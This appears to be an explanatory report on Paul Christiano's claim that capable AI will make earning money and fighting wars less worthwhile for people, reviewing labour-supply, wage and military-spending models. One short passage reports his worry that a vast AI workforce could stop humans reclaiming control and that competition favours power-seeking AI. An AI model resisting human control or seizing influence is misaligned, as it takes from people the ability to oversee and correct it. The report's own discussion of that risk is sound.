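# Why capable AI would give people less reason to earn money or fight wars

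## What the claim says and what makes an hour of work worthwhile

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some of the work that firms used to pay people to do, and armies already use machines for some tasks that soldiers used to do. If AI systems improve until they do nearly all such work better and more cheaply than people can, people will have less reason to spend time on it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said in October 2023 that, as AI improves, it will be "less and less worthwhile" for people to spend any of their time trying to make money or fight wars. AI systems will do both on their behalf, while people own shares in the companies the systems run.

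Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. He led alignment research at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2017 to 2021, then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is now a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board. His training is in theoretical computer science. He made the remark in passing while answering an interviewer, and he didn't base it on an economic model or data. This report has to take some of the reasoning from his earlier interviews and essays.

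### The future Christiano described

In the 2023 interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano for a concrete picture of a good world after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly everything a person can do. Christiano answered that it depends on "how good is good". He usually pictures a world that he thinks is likely and about as good as people can realistically get. Groups of people still compete economically and militarily in that world, but AI systems do more and more of the competing. They run the companies that compete for customers, while a person like Christiano puts some money in a fund and hardly takes part. He admitted that this may not be the world anyone would most love, since it still has a lot of war.

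In the very long run, he expects a strong world government and very little war. War harms everyone, so he sees it as a problem of how to organise society that humanity should eventually solve, perhaps sooner with AI doing much of the thinking. But he expects a long period before that with many states and economic powers. In his remark about fighting, he is describing who would fight during that period, not predicting that AI will bring peace.

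He accepts a second-best world because he expects the technology to arrive within years, unless governments or companies coordinate to slow it down, while deciding what should succeed humanity, if anything should, would naturally take generations. He wants to keep the technological change from forcing the social one. People could let AI systems run companies and fight wars without handing over the future, but this requires AI that people are happy to delegate to. He said that if developers cannot build such AI, they should not be building the technology.

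Two years earlier, on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why this condition matters so much. When ordinary employees misbehave, they may embezzle a little money, and their employer can hire someone else. Once people have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, there may be no one else to hire, and the AI workforce would be powerful enough to stop any attempt to take the work back. Christiano also has a moral concern. He told Patel there is a significant chance that people will eventually build AI systems whose mistreatment would be a very serious matter. In that case, he would not want companies to build them in large numbers and put them to work for profit.

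In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano was discouraging about whether people can hold out for AI that they have good reason to trust. He said that competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason there is a problem with AI at all. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, a cautious person could keep some land and savings and take things slowly. In reality, people can lose their property in war. Even without war, whoever advances faster ends up with a larger share of the world's resources, because most of them (he was thinking partly of space) are still unclaimed. So anyone who goes slowly while others hurry risks losing out. He guessed that without any competition the problem might still be a third as large, because most people want nicer things next year and would use AI as soon as it was practical.

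Christiano was talking about the safety of AI, but the argument also applies to work and war. If AI managers are better, a company that insists on human managers loses ground to a rival that has dropped them. But Christiano expected that competition would also, by default, push developers towards AI that is good at gaining influence or winning conflicts, at the expense of AI that reliably does what people want. The future he sketched in 2023 depends on people delegating under that pressure while still being careful about which AI they delegate to.

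### Labour, capital and the four parts of the claim

Labour is human work, mental or physical, that produces something of value. Capital is everything else that is productive, such as machines, data centres, software and land, together with the shares and other claims through which people own these things. Most of what a country produces in a year becomes somebody's income, either as pay for labour or as a return to the owners of capital. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, defines the labour share as the share of output paid as wages.

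Christiano told 80,000 Hours that about two-thirds of gross domestic product goes to labour. He said that if AI makes human labour obsolete and markets otherwise work as usual, labour's share falls to roughly zero and everything goes to the owners of capital. An ordinary person would then need either savings or a state that uses capital to fund payments to its citizens. He estimated a 15 per cent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years of the interview and a 35 per cent chance within twenty, but said he felt very unsure of both numbers.

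His example of an owner in 2023 was someone with an index fund, which holds every company on a published list in fixed proportions. The investor does not have to guess which companies will do well and has almost nothing to do after buying, whereas someone who picks shares for a living is still working, in a sense. Because an index fund requires about as little work as any form of ownership can, it is a good test case for a world where AI does the managing.

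The claim then splits into four parts:

- An hour of human work pays less and less compared with the income that people get in other ways.
- An hour of human soldiering likewise achieves less and less compared with what a state can get from machines.
- People delegate both activities to AI systems.
- People remain the owners of what the AI systems run, and so receive the proceeds.

Any of these could turn out true while another turns out false. Wages might collapse while laws keep people in some jobs. Machines might do most of the killing in a war that still kills thousands of soldiers. AI systems might run every large company for the benefit of a few families or, in the worst case, of no human being.

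Christiano discussed several of these possibilities in his 2014 essay, *Three impacts of machine intelligence*. He expected wages to fall, "probably very far", and the great majority of people not to work. The remaining workers would mostly hold service jobs where customers want a human. New wealth would reach people mainly "because they own some of the machines". He was less hopeful that ownership would bring much control. He asked readers to imagine a minority of 7 billion people trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and then of 70 trillion. He found close human management implausible at that scale, especially with machines that plan better than their managers. A shareholder could legally own a company staffed by such machines and have very little idea what it was doing. People also dispute whether such ownership would last.

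The pattern fits soldiering less well than paid work, because a worker decides whether the pay is worth the time, while a government decides whether to fight and with what. A soldier may have volunteered on the same basis as a worker, but many governments can conscript. So what matters is largely how much another soldier would improve the government's chances in a war, compared with spending the same money on machines. Capital may become more important to military force in any case. Christiano suggested to Patel that people could become rich enough for a private individual to build a thousand tanks, and that states would have to forbid it.

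### The choice between work and free time

Someone who works for an hour gives up an hour of free time. Economists call the value of the best alternative use of that hour its opportunity cost. The worker weighs this against what the pay will buy, which matters less to someone who already has plenty.

*Unit 3 Doing the best you can*, a chapter in CORE Econ's open textbook, gives the example of a student with 70 days of summer break and a shop job that pays $90 a day. The student plans to work 36 days. Then a stranger offers a gift of $1,000. A day off still costs $90 in lost pay, but the student now wants about five more of them. If instead the daily wage rises to $130, the student chooses to work 40 days. The raise makes the student richer, which is a reason to work less, but it also makes each day off more expensive, which is a reason to work more, and here the second effect is larger. A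 student with other tastes might save the $1,000 and work as much as before.

To find the point at which someone stops working altogether, it helps to have a formula, and Williams (2020), in *Lecture 1 Labor Supply*, derives one. Take a person who has 80 hours a week to divide between work and free time. She can earn a wage of *w* dollars an hour. She also has *N* dollars a week of unearned income, which is income she receives without working, such as dividends, rent or a state payment. She values consumption and free time by their logarithms:

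satisfaction = log(consumption) + log(free time)

The logarithm means equal percentage gains count equally. An extra $100 a week therefore helps her far more when she lives on $200 than when she lives on $5,000, and an extra free hour helps her more when she has few of them.

If she works *H* hours, she can spend *wH + N* dollars and has 80 − *H* hours to herself. One more hour of work adds *w* dollars, which raises her satisfaction by about *w*/(*wH + N*). It also takes away a free hour, which lowers her satisfaction by about 1/(80 − *H*). She should keep adding hours until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. Setting the two equal and solving for *H* gives her best hours of work:

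*H* = (80 − *N*/*w*) / 2

When the formula gives a negative number, she does not work. The table applies the formula to several cases. The last column shows how much more unearned income she would need to be equally well off without a job, which is a fair measure of what the job is worth to her.

| Hourly wage | Unearned income per week | Hours of work | Earnings per week | Worth of the job per week |
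|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $0 | 40 | $1,000 | $500 |
| $25 | $1,000 | 20 | $500 | $125 |
| $25 | $1,500 | 10 | $250 | about $31 |
| $25 | $2,000 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| $12.50 | $1,000 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| $50 | $2,000 | 20 | $1,000 | $250 |
| $50 | $4,000 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

If she earns $25 an hour, her first $1,000 a week of unearned income halves her hours but cuts what the job is worth to her by three-quarters. With $1,500 a week, she still works ten hours, though she would give up the job for another $31. So work can lose most of its value to people well before they stop doing it, and employment counts would show this late.

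Only the ratio of unearned income to the wage affects her hours. She stops working when *N* reaches 80 times *w*, which is what she would earn if she worked every available hour. This can happen because her pay falls. With $1,000 a week from other sources, she quits when her wage drops from $25 to $12.50. It can also happen because her other income grows faster than her pay. In the last row she stays at home even though her wage has doubled to $50, because her unearned income has reached $4,000. Economists call the lowest wage that draws a person into work the "reservation wage", which in this example is *N*/80. Neri notes in *Labor & Personnel Economics* that a rise in non-labour income can lead someone to leave work entirely.

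This matters for Christiano's claim because economists' models differ on whether AI would lower wages. The claim can hold even if wages rise, as long as income from capital rises much faster and people receive that income.

Higher pay by itself has much less effect on hours worked. For someone with no unearned income, the formula gives 40 hours at any wage, because the two effects of a raise cancel exactly. The historical record is more mixed, but it does not show people abandoning work as they get richer. According to CORE Econ, living standards have risen hugely in many countries since 1870, but people in some places kept working just as hard and consumed more, while people in others took much more free time.

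The numbers in the table depend on her tastes. Williams also gives a version in which free time can count for more or less than consumption. If it counts double, she works about 27 hours a week at $25 an hour when she has no other income, and stops working once she has $1,000 a week in unearned income. If it counts half, she keeps working until her unearned income reaches $4,000 a week. Commuting and other fixed costs can make a very short working week pointless, so she might stop at a lower unearned income than the formula suggests. On the other hand, the formula treats work only as lost free time, and many people like their jobs or the standing a job gives them. Researchers have measured how much people cut back on work when they receive unearned income.

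The formula also covers only one week at a time, so it leaves out saving. Someone who expects wages to collapse in ten years has a good reason to work harder now and buy shares while an hour's wages still buy a decent number of them. Work might well become more worthwhile for a while before it becomes less so. Christiano himself gave similar advice in 2018, when he told 80,000 Hours that the basic response to expecting AI is to save more and acquire capital, although he thought shares were expensive at the time.

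For people who own nothing, *N* is zero and the formula gives 40 hours of work a week whether pay is $25 an hour or 25 cents, so falling pay does not reduce their hours. At 25 cents, they earn $10 a week. In *Machine intelligence and capital* (2014), Christiano considered a world in which cheap machine intelligence has driven wages below subsistence, the least that a person can live on. Anyone in that world without shares, land or a claim on the state would lose their living, whether or not they wanted more free time.

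## Economic models of human pay when AI can do all work

People who own nothing care about the level of wages, meaning what an hour of work will buy. People with shares or a claim on the state also care how wages compare with unearned income, which the labour share (the fraction of national income paid to workers) roughly indicates. If wages double while national income grows a hundredfold, workers live better, but the labour share falls to a fiftieth of what it was. In the standard models, the labour share falls towards zero once AI can do all human work. Economists disagree more about whether wages would fall too.

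### Wages limited by the cost of compute

*We Won’t be Missed*, by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), models an economy that produces everything by completing tasks. Tasks can be done by people or by computer systems, which use compute, the capacity to run computations. The compute needed to replace an hour of human work varies by task. It might be 3 units for bookkeeping and 40 for nursing, and it is infinite for work that no machine can do. The model has constant returns to scale, so doing twice as much of every task doubles output.

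Restrepo then assumes that researchers eventually find a way to do every task with a finite amount of compute, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. Machines can then do everything, but using them for everything may still be wasteful, because compute used for one task is not available for another. For physical work, he counts the energy that machines need together with the compute. He acknowledges that some people would rather see a human therapist, but he assumes that enough compute can make up for the missing human, for instance through a system with perfect knowledge of the client and no fatigue.

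Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if keeping the amount of it fixed would either cap the economy's output or make an extra unit of the task valuable without limit. Producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and defending the country are probably bottlenecks. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays bounded. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, design and customer support as examples, and suspects that academic economics is one too. These are only illustrations, since the boundary depends on what people in the future want.

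Suppose only people repair power lines, and these repairs are a bottleneck. The number of workers is fixed while growing compute expands everything else, so an extra hour of repair becomes more and more valuable. The amount of compute that could replace that hour stays the same. Eventually the hour is worth more than that compute would yield anywhere else, and firms start using compute for repairs too. The same happens with every other bottleneck. People can still repair power lines alongside machines, but their hourly pay now equals the value of the compute that could replace an hour of their work.

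Suppose an hour of a line repairer's work takes 10 units of compute to replicate, and each unit yields $2 in its best use elsewhere. An employer who hires the repairer for an hour frees up compute worth $20. No employer will pay more than that, because the machine would be cheaper. As long as machines do some of the same work, competition between employers keeps the wage from falling below $20. A worker who can do several tasks earns most in the one that would take the most compute to replicate.

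In supplementary work, the wage can be lower. Employers leave a task entirely to people only when people already supply so much of it that another hour of their work is worth less than the compute needed to replace it. So pay is limited even in jobs that machines never take over.

Restrepo measures the whole human workforce in units of compute. Labour's share of income is then at most the human units divided by the total of human and machine units. If all human work equals 100 million units and machines supply 1 billion, labour gets at most about 9 per cent of income. If machines supply 100 billion, that falls to about 0.1 per cent, though the line repairer still earns $20 an hour.

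Restrepo gives figures of perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain, about 10^21 for all the world's computers, and perhaps 10^54 for computers in the distant future. On those figures, today's computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so under the formula, labour could receive nearly all income at the start but almost none in the distant future. The brain figures are rough, though, and an AI system may need much more or much less compute than a brain to do the same job.

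The effect of better algorithms on wages depends on how widely they apply. If a new method halves only the compute needed to repair power lines, the repairer's wage limit drops to roughly $10. The repairer might then switch to a task that takes 7 units to replicate and pays about $14. But if the method halves the compute needed for every task, each unit does twice as much work and yields $4. Replicating the repairer's work then takes 5 units at $4 each, so the wage stays at $20. In the example with 1 billion machine units, output rises from $2.2 billion to $4.2 billion, and labour's share falls from 9 per cent to just under 5.

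Christiano's claim would hold in this economy for anyone who owns compute, even though nobody's wage has fallen. The repairer's wage stays at $20 while income from compute keeps growing. By the rule for choosing between work and free time, a repairer with enough of that income would eventually stop working. For a repairer who owns no compute, an hour of work is as worthwhile as before.

Restrepo even argues that workers as a group earn more than they did before AI. Suppose a small group of typical workers moves to a zone without AI and produces things the old way. With constant returns to scale, they produce as much there as they used to earn. If they earned less than that outside the zone, the move would raise total output. But competitive markets already get as much output as they can from people and machines, so the move can't raise it. Average pay outside the zone must therefore be at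 least as high as it was before AI, though some workers can still earn less than they did.

How wages change on the way to this point depends on whether compute or know-how is in short supply. If the methods exist but compute is scarce, firms automate each task gradually, workers move to other tasks, and total wages rise smoothly. If compute is plentiful but the methods are missing, each discovery lets machines take over a task at once. People who do the last tasks in their field that machines can't may earn a large premium, which disappears when somebody finds a method. For them, work could become more worthwhile for years and then suddenly much less so.

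Restrepo also considers AI that does scientific research. In this version of his model, better technology makes both people and machines more productive, so an hour of human work becomes more valuable every year and wages rise without limit. Output grows even faster because the amount of compute is also growing, so the labour share still goes to zero.

### Comparative advantage

Many people answer fears about machines with the theory of trade. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if doing it means giving up less of other things than a trading partner would, even if the partner is better at everything. An architect who is also a fast typist still gains by paying someone else to type, because each hour spent typing is an hour not spent on design. By the same logic, AI systems that are better than people at everything should still leave people the tasks where the gap is smallest.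 Restrepo's result that machines end up doing every bottleneck task seems to contradict this.

Restrepo answers that comparative advantage doesn't require both sides to specialise. When one trading partner is enormous, as AI is here, it produces both goods and its costs set the price. For example, an economy might need equal numbers of meals and repairs, with 1,000 people doing one repair each and machines doing all the cooking. If the machines can cook a million meals, most of that capacity is useless, because there are only 1,000 repairs to go with the meals. The economy does better by moving a lot of its compute into repairs. People can keep doing repairs, which are still their comparative advantage, but a repair now sells for what it costs a machine to do one.

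Comparative advantage also guarantees only some gain from trade, which may be tiny. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (January 2025), the researcher Matthew Barnett points out that the principle is compatible with wages too low to buy food. The economist Philip Trammell is less worried about wages. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he compares human workers with Italians, who earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, even though everyone else together earns far more.

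The Italian comparison leaves out the difficulty of working together. Interviewing Trammell in June 2026, Patel suggested that firms will one day organise production around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Adding a person to such a process could be slow and risky. Trammell agreed, adding that one human step can lower the quality or speed of the finished product. Such a firm might turn down a person who offered to work for free. Restrepo's model doesn't include this difficulty, so it may make people look more employable than they would be.

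### Doubts about Restrepo's assumptions

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) accept in *Discussion*, a formal response to Restrepo's paper, that growth could depend on compute instead of workers. But they consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, while today's economy is already partly automated. They also cite research by David Autor and Thompson showing that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

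Pay can fall for some workers long before AI can do all work. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) study an economy in which AI replaces only some kinds of work. Routine coders and translators compete with AI directly, so their wages fall as it gets cheaper. The wages of the engineers and researchers who build AI grow faster than national income. The wages of doctors, teachers and managers, whom AI doesn't replace in this model, grow as fast as national income.

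Whether AI raises or lowers average pay depends on how easily firms can replace people with it. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, derives a threshold below which AI raises wages by making workers more productive and above which it lowers them. Yango finds that standard estimates put the real economy well below this threshold. But those estimates come from a time when machines needed people to work with them, so they are weak evidence about AI that can work alone.

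Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. Better algorithms have made up for some of this slowdown, though they have limits too. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already do, employing people would still make financial sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

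One of the paper's examples is out of date. In 2025, the best AI system scored 16 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, while people averaged 62 per cent. The paper suggested that matching people on such tasks might take many times more compute and greatly delay AGI. Later systems have scored well above 16 per cent.

Compute has stayed expensive, however. Patel noted in June 2026 that an H100, a chip many AI companies use, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out. He attributed this to smarter models making compute more valuable. In the line repairer's example, the $2 has gone up. Wages don't have to rise too, because the same progress reduces the number of units of compute needed to replace a worker.

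### Models in which wages fall

When one of two inputs becomes more plentiful, economists call the inputs gross complements if its share of income shrinks and gross substitutes if its share grows. Extra bookkeeping can't easily make up for missing plumbing, so bookkeeping and plumbing are gross complements. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat all tasks as gross complements. In their model, machines gradually become able to do more tasks, starting with those that need the least compute.

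Each step of automation raises wages by making the economy more productive and lowers them by crowding workers into the remaining tasks. At first the productivity effect is larger, but with a fixed amount of capital the crowding effect eventually becomes larger. Labour stops being scarce once the share of tasks that machines can do reaches capital divided by the sum of capital and labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that share is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In one example with this ratio, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 per cent. Beyond the 91 per cent threshold, a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital.

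More capital can postpone the fall, so wages depend on a race between automation and saving. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
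| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

After the collapse, wages settle at the level workers would earn with no automation. This fits with Restrepo's zone without AI, though his conclusion sounds much more cheerful because his starting point is different. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with machines already doing about 61 per cent of tasks, which gives workers a higher wage to lose. With those starting values, their wage formula gives a fall of about 64 per cent. So Thompson and colleagues are right that workers could be better off than they would be without any machines and still be much worse off than they are today.

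The outlook for wages gets worse when Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, and give it a tenth of national income. Wages then peak after about ten years, even with business-as-usual automation. Labour stops being scarce after 25 years, because the shortage of minerals keeps people from building enough capital. But if AI automates research, technology can improve fast enough for wages to recover from a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects in reality but don't model them together, so their results don't show which would be stronger.

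Barnett's argument for wages below subsistence also starts from a scarce resource, in this case land. He uses a standard formula in which output depends on labour, capital and land, and counts AI workers as labour. Companies can add AI workers and capital, but not land. If land earns a tenth of national income, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital cuts the wage in half, because 1,000^−0.1 is about 0.5. Technology that doubled productivity would cancel this out.

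That gives technology a good chance of keeping wages up for many years, which Barnett considers plausible. But he argues that progress has to stop eventually. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. After progress stops, adding AI workers keeps pushing wages down. In an economy with only human workers, wages couldn't stay below subsistence, because people would starve and labour would become scarce again. But AI workers only need enough energy to run, which might cost less than feeding a person. Their owners could also bid up the price of land until people who live on wages couldn't afford food.

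In Epoch AI's article, Barnett also describes how wages could fall faster. Computer hardware is much easier to multiply than railways or factories, so AI workers could quickly outnumber the equipment available for them to use. He guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. He doesn't calculate these odds from the model, which shows how wages could fall that far but not when.

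Restrepo concedes that his argument about a zone without AI fails if people have to compete with AI for land. But he says total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, so landowners would gain more than workers lost. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), a post on a company blog, likewise predicts that most people will be much better off as wages collapse, because wages are not their only income. Both arguments depend on people owning assets.

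### The comparison with horses

People might worry that AI will replace them as engines replaced horses. According to *1938* (2013), a short web article on American farm animals, the number of horses on US farms fell from a peak of 21.4 million in 1915 to 10.8 million by the start of 1939, mainly because of tractors and other machinery. The average value of a horse fell by only a fifth, from $105.85 in 1910–14 to $84.40, so farmers adjusted mostly by keeping fewer horses.

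Farmers had no reason to feed a horse whose work was worth less than its feed, even though horses always had a comparative advantage in some job, the one where they were least far behind tractors. This is Barnett's subsistence problem. An equivalent of Restrepo's zone without AI wouldn't have helped the horses either, because the farmers owned the pasture and could use it for something else.

The number of horses fell with demand for their labour because breeders stopped producing horses that nobody would buy. The human population doesn't follow demand for labour in that way. People can also own land and shares, and vote for payments to themselves. The horse figures therefore show how labour can lose its market, but not how people would live afterwards.

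Horses also kept a role that machines couldn't fill. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* reports that US farms had 3.7 million horses and related animals in 2002, up 19 per cent in five years. An industry group estimated that the whole country had 9.2 million horses in 2003, including the many that don't live on farms. Few of these animals pull ploughs, but people who ride for pleasure still want a horse.

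Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel that people may differ from working horses in that customers care who does the work. Nobody cared whether a horse or an engine moved a load, as long as it arrived. If customers value a service less when a machine provides it, the human worker is part of what they are buying.

### Goods that people want from other people

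Economists describe a good as human-intrinsic if buyers value it partly because a person provides it. A live concert is an obvious example. In his 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas applies the idea much more broadly, to what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. For example, AI might do most of a doctor's work, but patients might still pay extra for a person to explain the diagnosis and support them. Imas expects spending to move towards such services as machines make everything else cheap. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall, but he doesn't expect it to reach zero.

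Imas's main evidence comes from past changes in what people buy. About 40 per cent of American workers were in farming in 1900, compared with less than 2 per cent today. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the money they saved on other things. Imas cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three-quarters of such shifts to people getting richer and about a quarter to changes in prices. Rich people today also spend more on relational services. In 2022, the top fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, but the gap was much wider for eating out, entertainment and education.

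Imas and a colleague also tested the preference directly by asking people to bid for art prints. Bids for a human-made print were 44 per cent higher when there was only one copy instead of many, while bids for an AI-made print were 21 per cent higher. Imas told Patel that the number of copies made no difference for the AI print, which is a stronger result than the one in his essay. Either way, the experiment supports the idea that people see AI products as easy to copy. It doesn't show what share of a much larger income people would spend on human work.

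Trammell uses a simple formula to show how a mild taste for human work could keep the labour share high. A person's satisfaction *u* depends on the amount of machine-made goods, *K*, and the amount of human work, *L*:

*u* = 10(1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*)

Here e is about 2.718, so e^−*K* shrinks quickly as *K* grows. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 points of satisfaction and human work at most 1, so this person could live well without any human work. Another unit of machine-made goods adds about 10e^−*K* points, while another unit of human work always adds about 0.37 points if *L* stays at 1. Prices follow these gains, because otherwise people could do better by buying less of one thing and more of the other.

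| Machine-made goods per person (*K*) | Points from one more unit | Machine-made goods that a unit of labour buys | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 810 | 99% |

At *K* = 10, people have almost everything machines can offer. Extra machine-made goods add so little that people would give up 810 of them for one more unit of human work. Wages and the labour share both rise sharply. A singer could buy vast amounts of machine-made goods with an hour's pay, but still only about an hour of another singer's time.

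Machines could build more machines without any human help while people still wanted to watch human dancers. Standard models tend to leave out this possibility because they represent everything the economy makes as a single product that people can either consume or invest. Restrepo rules it out by assuming that enough compute can replace anyone. Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute can replace athletes, whose struggle is part of what fans pay for. If they are right, the cost of compute does not limit how much an athlete can earn.

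Laws could also protect human work. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for those a society may choose to keep for people, such as the jobs of priests, judges and lawmakers. If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. The economy loses little output at first, but in their simulation it eventually loses almost all it could have produced. Keeping human judges would also become harder to defend if AI judges were clearly fairer. Trammell told Patel that he sees such protections as temporary, because more efficient systems run by AI would tend to outcompete the protected ones.

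### Why the labour share might fall anyway

Trammell doesn't expect his formula to hold in the long run, partly because human work is not the only thing that will stay scarce. Natural resources, unspoilt beaches and historical artefacts could also take a growing share of people's spending. Mining makes up 1.2 per cent of the US economy, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 per cent. Weapons and other goods that people buy to outdo a rival could absorb a lot of income as well.

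His best objection concerns time. A concert takes up an evening that the audience could spend on something else, and machines will keep improving the alternatives. In the essay for Forethought, he changes the formula so that *L* is the fraction of a person's time spent on a human-intrinsic good, and *N* is the quality of what machines offer:

*u* = (1 − *L*) × *N*(1 − e^−*K*) + *L*

Time spent with the human performer is worth 1 point, and the same time with machine entertainment is worth *N*(1 − e^−*K*). If *N* is 2 and machine-made goods are plentiful, a person who goes to the concert gains 1 point but gives up almost 2, so they would stay at home even if the ticket were free. Trammell notes that rich people who prefer a driverless Waymo taxi wouldn't take an Uber with a driver even if it were free. The same applies to appetite and space at home, since every meal cooked by a human takes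 the place of one that a machine might cook better.

If people no longer cared whether a human performed a service, wages would fall as well as labour's share of income. A performer whom nobody wants to watch, for example, would have to find other work, where a person can earn no more than the compute to do the same job would cost. Trammell expects wages to rise once machines can do everything, but he thinks they could fall to zero for reasons like this.

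The formula exaggerates the effect, though, because it treats each hour with a human as equally valuable, so people spend either all their time on human-intrinsic goods or none. Someone who values the first hour with a human teacher much more than the tenth would keep some lessons. Some services also save the buyer time. A childminder gives parents a free afternoon, which becomes more valuable as they find better ways to spend it. The objection is therefore stronger against concerts than against much of the care work Imas has in mind.

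New products are another reason to doubt that people would spend much of their income on human work. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and almost no spending goes to singers even now. Coca-Cola's original drink has fallen from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth because companies kept inventing other drinks. AI could invent new things for people to want much faster than people have.

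Imas replies that machine-made goods replaced craftwork when most people had little money, and that tastes may shift back once basic goods are cheap enough. He points to how much billionaires spend on handmade things and personal services. In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell answers that the rich have probably bought more of these than the poor since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, and they still spend almost nothing on human performers. Spending by today's billionaires can't show what people will want once there are new products to buy.

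The history of computing fits Imas's view better. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, but Patel cited a finding by the economist Chad Jones that computing takes a shrinking share of the economy. A huge supply of something can make it so cheap that total spending on it falls. If this happens to machine labour, human work could keep a large share of the economy. The high rent for AI chips suggests that computing's share may no longer be shrinking, now that companies have found new uses for compute.

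Historical evidence can't settle the dispute, because nobody has yet seen what people do with their money when machines can make almost everything by themselves. Every product so far has involved human labour somewhere in its supply chain. Trammell told Patel that capital receives only about half the value of computers and electronics in the US when the whole supply chain is included.

Most workers might not benefit even if labour's share of national income stays above zero, because, as Trammell points out, a few top entertainers could earn nearly all of it. Everyone else's wages would then make up a shrinking part of national income, and a typical worker who also owned some stock could find that an hour's pay added very little to their income.

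## Theories of why states replace soldiers with machines

Many governments can conscript people, so a theory of why people would stop fighting wars has to explain what governments want from soldiers and whether machines can provide it. The answer depends partly on how strong a government's rivals are, since that affects how much military strength it needs.

### What soldiers and machines cost

A government pays for a soldier's wages, food and training, then for medical care or compensation after an injury, and it pays the family after a death. Deaths also reduce its public support. For a machine, it pays the purchase price, upkeep and the wages of the people who run it. A government that wants the most military strength for its money will move spending from soldiers to machines as long as the last dollar spent on machines adds more strength than the last dollar spent on soldiers.

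Conscription hides part of the cost of a soldier, because the conscript gives up a civilian wage that the government doesn't fully replace. This makes conscription a tax collected as labour, and commanders may use soldiers more wastefully as a result. *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties* (Horowitz, Simpson and Stam, 2011) compared casualties in wars between states and found that volunteer armies lose far fewer soldiers than conscript armies. A government with cheap conscripts also has less reason to buy machines, at least until the deaths turn the public against it.

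### How rivalry forces the choice

Suppose two states each spend 100 units of money on their armies, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. Each unit of money buys 1 unit of strength if spent on soldiers, or 3 if spent on machines.

| State A buys | State B buys | Strength of A and B | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Soldiers | 100 and 100 | 50% |
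| Soldiers | Machines | 100 and 300 | 25% |
| Machines | Soldiers | 300 and 100 | 75% |
| Machines | Machines | 300 and 300 | 50% |

If A keeps its soldiers while B switches to machines, A's chance of winning falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and A would have to triple its spending to get back to 50. A is better off with machines whatever B does. Once both have switched, each has the same chance as before, but if only one went back to soldiers, its chance would fall to 25 per cent.

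Real armies use both, because infantry and tanks each make the other more effective. A formula that allows for this is

strength = (√*S* + √(*kM*))²

where *S* is spending on soldiers, *M* is spending on machines and *k* is how much strength a unit of spending on machines would buy by itself. The strongest army for a given budget spends 1/(1 + *k*) of it on soldiers. When *k* is 3, that is a quarter, and the mixed army has a strength of 400, compared with 300 for machines alone. When *k* is 99, soldiers get 1 per cent. They never become useless under this formula, but a government has less and less reason to spend money on them. It would be different if every machine needed a fixed crew. Better machines would then make trained crews more valuable.

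### Why cheap weapons may not reduce military spending

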